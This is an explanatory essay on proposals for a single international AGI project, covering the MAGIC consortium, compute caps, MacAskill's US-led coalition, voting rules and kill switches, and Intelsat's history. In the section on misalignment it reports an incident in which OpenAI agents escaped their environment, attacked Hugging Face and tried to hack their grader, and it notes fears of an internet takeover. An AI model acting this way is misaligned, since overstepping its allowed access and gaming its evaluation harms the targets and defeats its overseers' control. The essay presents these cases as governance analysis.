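# A Single International AGI Project: Whether It Would Hold Together and How It Could Fail

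## What a single AGI project would be, and why it is proposed

A single AGI project is a proposed arrangement in which only one organisation is allowed to train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, either within a stated territory or worldwide. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a collection of systems, able to do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it. Supporters of a single project fear that this competition will produce dangerous systems, and want to end it by putting all the leading work into one organisation. Some want one government to own the project, while others prefer a consortium that several states would own and govern under a treaty. Either version may come with a moratorium, a ban on training AI systems above a set threshold outside the project.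 Critics doubt that states would keep to such a deal, object to the power it would concentrate, or expect a large closed institution to create its own dangers.

### Developers who say they would rather go slower

A single AGI project is meant to address a problem that AI developers themselves describe. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said he would prefer it. Both said they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He also said he had long wanted an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. Wright (2026), in *Which AI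 Titan should you root for?*, remarked that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree.

Support for pacing AI development grew as the year went on. Fortune (2026) reported that staff of rival companies asked Washington in July to back international tools for doing so. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had all endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But that week the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not.

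People disagree about how far to trust these statements. The former Trump official David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise their talk was a bid for favourable regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. However, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match this (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier work after a security incident in the summer. These are real steps, but much smaller than the one at issue, which is letting a rival get ahead.

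Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only an enforced agreement will restrain them. Hassabis and Amodei describe something closer to a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Good evidence that the others are holding back might then be enough to prevent a race. A single project is a strong remedy for either problem, but it may be stronger than a trust dilemma requires.

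### The terms of the argument

People often set different bars for AGI. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a slightly lower bar than essentially all such work. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had specified a definition or a test. It also reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in the standard set-up, and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A treaty that took effect "when AGI is near" would invite the same kind of argument, which is a good reason to tie the rules to something easier to measure.

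The usual candidate for control is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. In training, a system learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Frontier training, the training of the most capable systems of the day, can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the best target for regulators, because they can detect, measure and withhold it, and because a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because people can copy them. A government could therefore police a ban on rival training by watching chips and data centres, but the project would have to guard its own weights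 closely, since anyone who copies them has the system.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The example most often cited in 2026 is the incident behind OpenAI's pause, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents left its intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

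Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it might come soon after AGI. Amodei writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If that continues, developers may have little time after the first AGI to find and correct their mistakes before a much stronger system exists.

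### The case against racing, step by step

In this debate, "racing" means developing AGI faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if no rival were close behind.

1. Safety work takes time, staff and compute that a developer could spend on making its systems more capable.
2. A developer with a rival close behind loses ground by doing that work, so it does less than it would choose to do alone.
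3. The rivals are in the same position, and all of them end up with less safety work than each would prefer.
4. If only one organisation may train frontier systems, it has no rival to lose ground to.
5. It can therefore take the time to understand each system before it builds a stronger one.

How much time a single project could spend on safety depends on which countries it covers. A developer that pauses for safety work keeps its lead over its nearest rival only if the pause is shorter than the lead. Amodei argues similarly that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, merging the American companies would not by itself provide that time. The merger would remove domestic rivals and might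 lengthen the lead by pooling chips and staff, but the lead over foreign rivals would still limit the time available for safety. Only a worldwide project, with a ban that works, would remove that limit.

Step 4 assumes that nobody outside the project is building in secret or in defiance of the ban. That assumption gets weaker as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost a hundred million in two years and ten million in four. More states and firms would be able to break the ban, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous specialised systems may need little compute.

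Teams within a single organisation may also compete for chips, the director's favour or scientific credit, and the members of a consortium may each want the breakthrough to happen on their own territory. A team that expects to lose its budget to another team has much the same reason to skimp on safety as a company that expects to lose its customers to a competitor.

The last step also assumes that the project would use its extra time. A project with no rival could delay without being overtaken, but it would still need a reason to delay. Governments that have paid for the project will want results. Some reasons for haste have nothing to do with competition. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because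 models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now considers current models an almost endless source of such lessons.

Step 2 is also open to doubt, because rivalry can sometimes improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A project with no competitors would not face this pressure. However, the evidence is one chief executive's recollection of his own company's influence, and he grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

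### Four choices in the design

People who favour a "single project" can want very different institutions. The project's designers have to decide who owns it, who may build AGI outside it, who does the work, and who can order a halt.

Ownership decides who gets the profits and the power. One design, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would set up a single exclusive body for the whole world, while another, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would give control to a coalition led by the United States. Whether the race to build AGI ends depends on the rule about developing it outside the project. The project might hire its own staff and put them on one site, or contract the work to existing companies, a choice that depends partly on concerns about secrecy and internal rivalry. How easily the project can be halted depends largely on the voting rule. If every member must consent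 to each new training run, any state can stop the project, whether because it is worried or because it wants to extract a favour. Majority rule makes the project harder to block, but a worried minority may have to go along with a training run it opposes.

Four institutions that people often mention as models settled these matters in quite different ways.

| Institution | Who owns it | Who may build outside it | Who does the work | Who can order a halt |
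|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942–46), which built the first atomic bombs | The US government, through the Army | In practice nobody else in the United States; German and Soviet programmes lay beyond its reach | Army managers, universities and industrial contractors | The President, through the Army's chain of command |
| CERN (founded 1954) | Its member states | Anyone | Its own staff and visiting scientists | A council with one vote per member state |
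| Intelsat (founded 1964; a treaty organisation until 2001) | Member states' telecommunications bodies, in shares tied to use | Members after consulting Intelsat; non-members freely | At first the American company Comsat as manager, with contractors building the satellites | A board with votes weighted by investment |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (founded 1957) | Its member states | States build their own reactors; the agency builds none | Its own staff, among them inspectors who check what others build | Nobody in the agency can compel one; its board can demand correction and report a breach to the UN Security Council |

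The idea is named after CERN more often than after other institutions, and the name causes confusion. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a CERN council to which each state sends two delegates, one for the government and one for national science. The council decides by simple majority, so that no one member can dominate. This is an attractive model for a consortium, but CERN has never had the right to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. According to Chatham House, most of those who call for a "CERN for AI" want a public research body alongside the companies. Such a body would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on the companies for access to them, and the race to AGI would continue outside it. Hassabis proposes something different and much larger, a collaboration that itself takes the final steps to AGI.

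The IAEA is in the table for the opposite reason. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and keeps a reserve of nuclear fuel, but it builds no reactors, and people cite it as a model mainly because it inspects what others build. A single project that forbids training elsewhere would need similar inspectors as well as its own laboratories.

### An early map of the options

A 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, was an early attempt to classify possible international institutions for AI. It listed eight functions, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance.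 The most intrusive monitoring would involve inspecting data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it among its members. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together on the scale of CERN, with ample compute and access to companies' models, to make AI reliable and hard to misuse.

None of the paper's four proposed bodies is a single project, because none would have the sole right to train frontier systems. A single project would combine functions that the paper gave to three separate bodies: building the systems, doing the safety research, and controlling who else gets the inputs. Putting the models and the safety researchers in the same place would resolve two objections that the paper raised against its AI Safety Project, that companies might refuse access to their models and that safety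 researchers would end up far from the frontier. But the project would have to be exclusive, and enforcing that would be difficult. The paper came closest to the argument against racing in its discussion of the Collaborative, where it suggested that a strong neutral coalition might make falling behind less alarming for any one state. It called this idea speculative and warned that sharing powerful systems among many members could also spread dangerous ones.

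As of December 2026 no single AGI project exists, and governments and laboratories are discussing coordination among developers that would remain separate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working on a shared self-regulatory body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November Amodei outlined legislation for an industry of several competing companies, with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

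## One exclusive body for the whole world

The most ambitious plan for a single project, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give one body a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. The body's member states would ban such work everywhere else. The paper does not give its own definition of AGI. The ban would apply to any training run above a set amount of compute, so it would also cover many systems that fall well short of AGI.

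Under many proposals, inspectors test an AI system after its developer has finished training it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this may be too late, because a system can gain dangerous abilities during training. They want overseers to watch each training run as it happens and be able to abort it, and they conclude that all such training belongs in one facility. That conclusion does not quite follow, since inspectors with the same power could work inside several licensed companies.

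Their discussion of safer designs contains a better argument for the monopoly. They expect these designs to carry a "safety tax", meaning they would be less capable or slower to develop than conventional ones. They concede that none of the safer designs they have in mind could compete with conventional systems that had more compute. If so, developers will have little reason to build the safer designs until somebody keeps the conventional ones off the market. Regulators could instead order every company to use a safe design, but they would first have to know which design was safe.

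### The four features

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. It would be exclusive because it would have a monopoly, which they expect would also draw the best researchers, since nobody could do the work elsewhere. It would be safety-focused because its mandate would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, not as soon as possible.

The proposed security resembles that of a nuclear weapons site. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building, which might stand in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000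 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy can work. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. A consortium would also have to admit scientists from states that spy on one another.

To make the project collective, the United States and China might lead a founding group that promised from the start to let every other country join. Members would share the benefits, which would probably be scientific results at first, like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Sharing such results with one more country costs almost nothing. Income from general-purpose systems would come later, and members would need a rule for dividing it.

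The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that inclusion conflicts with security. It would have as many states as possible join the ban, but only a few carefully selected people do the most sensitive research. Even MAGIC's safety findings would be vetted before being shared with researchers from member states, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller system, for example, could also make the largest existing systems much more powerful. Many members would therefore give up the right to build advanced AI in return for benefits from a laboratory whose work they could not fully see.

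### How states would enforce the ban

Two compute thresholds would separate ordinary AI development from the work reserved for MAGIC. Training runs above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by the country hosting them. States would prohibit training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP as the limit for everyone outside MAGIC, but give no figure for the lower threshold.

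Each member state would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block any run above the limit. According to the paper, this would require no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But some developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would be checking on themselves. Member states would also have to verify one another's enforcement, perhaps through inspections like the IAEA's.

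Over the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips, so that nobody could quietly assemble enough of them. They would refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to any state that stayed out of the agreement or broke it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a companion paper, proposes sanctions as further pressure and access to MAGIC's technical expertise as a reward for joining.

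They also propose an emergency "kill switch". Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order a developer or its compute provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would rehearse this every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills would show how long a shutdown takes.

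### How low the cap is

Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 FLOP in 2023 as "around the size of ChatGPT". By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with ten billion weights, trained on fifteen trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10^10 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is just under the cap. Frontier models are far larger. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, and developers have spent heavily on computing since then. The gap in late 2026 is probably wider.

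The cap is also low compared with the thresholds in existing law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the European Union's AI Act places models above 10^25 FLOP in its "systemic risk" category, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10^26. MAGIC's members would ban training runs at one-tenth of the EU threshold.

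A ban at this level would therefore stop companies from training replacements for the leading models that people use now, as well as more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would leave most AI development alone, including narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection. That may be true by number of projects, but the ban would cover the general-purpose assistants that the public knows best.

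The draft treaty that accompanied these papers, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would go further by having states prohibit the use and possession of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. On a plain reading, governments would have to withdraw today's leading models. The draft also leaves a gap, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training at lower precision, so a company might argue that much of its training did not count.

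A low cap is also harder to police. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Hausenloy and colleagues use as their example, can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so about a thousand could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would have to find sites of that size, which are much smaller than the data centres behind frontier models. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Many more could manage a training run at the cap. MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the cap as better algorithms achieved more with less compute.

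### Proving safety before scaling up

MAGIC would begin with the largest models of its day, which in 2023 meant roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its researchers would redesign them to be easier to understand and have known limits on what they can do. They would first aim for a system that matched existing capability and was "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly expand its abilities. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

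Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would count as proof. They admit that there is no substantial evidence for safer architectures, and offer only a few candidates, such as "cognitive emulations", systems that would imitate human reasoning closely enough to share its limits. Miotti and Wasil are more specific. A developer might have to show that its system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They would also set a numerical limit on risk, as nuclear regulators do. But they add that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety this way in practice.

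If nobody can yet meet the standard, a MAGIC that followed its own rule might stop at the first stage and stay there for years. In practice, the plan would then be an indefinite ban plus a research laboratory. Its designers might well accept this, since they fear a premature AGI more than a late one. Governments that joined in the hope of cures and economic growth would be disappointed, and it is doubtful that they would let the project wait.

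Progress might also be slow because there would be only one project. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centralised, secretive project. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction. This would restore some diversity but make secrets harder to keep.

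Some people who support a cap reject MAGIC's exemption from it. A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online post of the draft treaty, called the exemption a very bad idea. The reader argued that a cap is needed because nobody, whether a company, an army or an international organisation, knows how to build AGI safely. Having no rivals might make MAGIC less likely to have an accident, but it would still not know how to build AGI safely, so the exemption's safety would depend on the rule about stopping.

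Scholefield and colleagues describe two other designs that limit the joint laboratory as well. Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would put a fixed ceiling on the laboratory's own work. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would define the limits by level of risk instead of compute.

| Proposal | Only the joint body may build above | Nobody may build above |
|---|---|---|
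| MAGIC, in Hausenloy and colleagues and in Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | No limit |
| Draft treaty by Miotti | No exemption for a joint body | 10^24 FLOP, until a new agency lifts the ban |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cass-Beggs and others | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

A fixed compute ceiling has an advantage over MAGIC's rule because outsiders can check whether a laboratory has exceeded it. Whether a laboratory has proved its system safe is far more open to argument, especially if the laboratory judges its own proof.

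### The claim to legitimacy

Supporters also say that an international project would have more legitimacy to make these decisions than a company or a single government. Sastry and colleagues make this argument in their 2024 paper on computing power. AGI would affect people everywhere, and a project that many states direct can claim to act for more of them. Miotti and Wasil quote Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, as calling it "deeply wrong" that a few private companies could make such choices without democratic oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues add that developing countries have little influence over global technology companies and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI.

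This is a good reason to prefer an international project to a national one, but a weaker reason to prefer a monopoly, because the same states could agree on rules for several companies and claim the same mandate. Miotti and Wasil cite polling from 2023 in which 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. A watchdog supervises other people's work, so the result is weak evidence that respondents would support a body that does all the work itself.

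Legitimacy would also depend on how the project made decisions, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote or who would appoint the director. These questions are unusually serious because the organisation might hold the world's only superintelligence. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal that builds on MAGIC, lists the concentration of power in unelected hands as one of the main dangers of AGI. It proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, with safeguards against such a concentration.

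### From a joint laboratory to a ban

Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national bans and later turn them into a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as a precedent. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas the equivalent substitutes here, safer AI designs, do not exist yet.

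*Taking control*, which Miotti and Wasil wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, included a timetable. One major country would cap AI training within its borders and build a kill switch. States would receive a draft treaty at another summit six months later, and most of the major AI powers would have signed it within a year, but none has signed such a treaty.

The next version of the plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024), gave the joint project a smaller role. It sets out a programme for ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded and runs. MAGIC was to open at once and take over frontier AI development, but *A Narrow Path* starts with "Safety", a phase of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second phase, "Stability", international bodies would keep those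 controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. The plan includes a joint research organisation, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Humanity would not develop the science needed for controllable transformative AI until the last phase, "Flourishing".

The current version of *Taking control*, dated September 2025 and with Miotti as its only author, still recommends MAGIC and the cap of 10^24 FLOP. But reissuing an old paper is weak evidence of present priorities, and in 2026 Miotti has campaigned publicly for a prohibition. In February, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti argued for a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) made the case again in June. A ban is compatible with opening a joint laboratory later, as the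 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path* both allow, but it does not require one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances, and does not give a joint laboratory the right to continue them.

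## A coalition led by the United States

MAGIC would aim to include every country, and its designers left open how members would vote. A small group of American allies would be easier to assemble, and the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it could secure most of the benefits. His proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. That should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

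MacAskill's definition of AGI is stricter than most, because it also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than human experts. Above all, he wants a project to have a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a short time, and to include some barrier to the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly matters to him mainly because it would allow pauses, and he thinks even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

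### Three alternatives, and the author's doubts

MacAskill expects that an international project would put more limits on any single government, have more legitimacy, and share more of the proceeds than one run by the United States alone. Pooled resources might also give the international project a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But it would be more bureaucratic, which could make it fall behind or blunder, and secrets would be harder to keep with more countries involved.

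A joint project would be more likely to have a monopoly than private companies under regulation, and governments might guard the model weights better. But it would also concentrate power more and perhaps lead to less innovation.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is more feasible than a project led by the United Nations. It would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. But it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which is a serious drawback for a plan meant to end racing.

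MacAskill is only tentatively in favour. He describes the note as work in progress, from a line of research that he does not plan to continue. He worries about how unusual the arrangement would be, about bad decisions and bureaucracy, and about concentrated power. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up progress only fairly modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If both happen, developers will have less need to stop and a monopoly will be worth less. Events since January 2026 count somewhat against both. Amodei reports that progress has sped up drastically, and commercial incentives did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

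### How the project would work

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the world cannot make advanced chips without them. Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to take part. Taiwan could buy a stake later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some other international bodies. MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy a stake too.

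One or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the AGI under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of everyone else. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the project's compute would match its latest model roughly two years later, and a rival with a third of the compute roughly one year later. Rivals would be buying more chips in the meantime, so the real lead would probably be shorter.

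Larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he would rather have more control over the pace of the final stage than more time before it. He expects far more safety work to become possible once AI systems can do research themselves. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the project does slow down then.

Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times MAGIC's cap. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research. Companies could therefore keep building quite large systems for other purposes, and the project's monopoly would be much narrower than MAGIC's.

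Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding governments would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI.

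MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing for dividing the weights. In practice the founders would probably divide the decryption key, which is much smaller. The project would hide the key *k* in a curve with five other coefficients chosen at random,

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and give each founder one point on it. Any six points fix the curve and reveal *k*, while five points are consistent with every possible key. This would protect stored copies well. It would do less for a system in use, because chips normally need the decrypted weights in order to run it, and half of those chips would be on American soil.

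MacAskill concedes that the United States might not tolerate the shared kill switches. He relays a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some of the equity. Other outsiders would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes this would make theft, sabotage and racing less attractive.

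China would be the hardest country to persuade to join. The treaty reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country were in good standing, China would receive about 1% of the project's equity. It could buy more, but 1% is a small return for giving up its own frontier AI, so the coalition would have to rely mostly on the threat of lost trade and the promise about sovereignty.

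### Who would decide

Votes would depend on equity, but not all equity would carry a vote.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear: the draft treaty promises non-members profits but not influence |
| Buyers of the remaining shares | 23% | Countries only; companies and individuals get profits but no votes |

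Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States, since everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes.

If every equity holder voted, the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders would hold 15 between them, which would bring the total to 67%, a third of a point more than needed. If a founder with more than a third of a point dissented, the rest would need votes from non-founders.

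This check on American power weakens as more of the equity goes to holders without votes. If companies bought the whole 23% for sale, and neither they nor countries in good standing could vote, only 67 points of equity would count, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 78%. It would reach two-thirds by itself once 22 points carried no vote, because 52 ÷ (100 − 22) = ⅔. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing, plus 12 of the 23 points for sale, would be enough. The United States would also start above two-thirds, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. Before the first sale, the United States would hold at least 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77 points).

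The requirement that six founders agree would then be the only formal check on the United States in major decisions. MacAskill's main text includes this requirement, but his draft treaty leaves it out. A real treaty would have to define "two-thirds". If it means two-thirds of existing votes, the United States could at first make every decision alone. If it means two-thirds of all equity, the allies would keep their veto, but the project might struggle to pass anything major.

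The treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company, limiting the values that developers may give the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging who is in good standing, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. It does not include starting, pausing or ending a training run. On a plain reading, these would be ordinary decisions, so the United States could order or refuse a halt to training against the wishes of every other member.

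The allies would have two less direct ways to stop a run. One is the project's responsible scaling policy, which would need approval by a two-thirds majority and would set out what developers must show before they build a stronger system. If the policy made a pause automatic after certain test results, no vote would be needed at the time. The other is to use the kill switches, though the draft treaty does not mention them. Adding "halts" to the list of major decisions would make stopping harder, because it would then take more votes to stop a run than to continue it. Requiring two-thirds of the founders to approve each new training run would instead let any four of them block a run.

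### If the project became a government

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar think these rules could matter far beyond AI. Their companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers what might happen if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. Whoever built the AGI would have to decide whose instructions it followed, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. With superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries, or stop them from building their own systems, before they could respond. The board could still hand power back, but nobody could force it to. They present this as one possibility among several, and as more likely if progress is fast, continues for a long time and depends little on anyone outside the project.

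They draw some tentative conclusions. Governments should lead the project, since companies' boards were not designed to control political power. Several governments should share it, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The first rules should expire, so that people could design permanent ones later with AGI's help. Countries' voting shares should be fixed, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

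Their preference for a coalition of democracies over a government of all countries is more contentious. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fear that pressing for one could lead it to act alone. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, which is hard to accept when the last one includes most of humanity. Finally, they cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. That is a large difference, though 31% is still not very reassuring.

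### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

The idea of rules that expire comes from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes its history. In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but officials expected that system to neglect poorer countries, where they hoped to win influence. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements.

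Votes depended on use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed partners with another 12.5%. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their help the United States could eventually pass these decisions even if all of Europe opposed them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

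Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The United States had won its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and it kept that promise with new agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40%, ended Comsat's management of the system after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Over the following decades Intelsat lost business to domestic and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. By 2001 the Cold War was over, the United States had less reason to support the organisation, and Intelsat's members privatised it.

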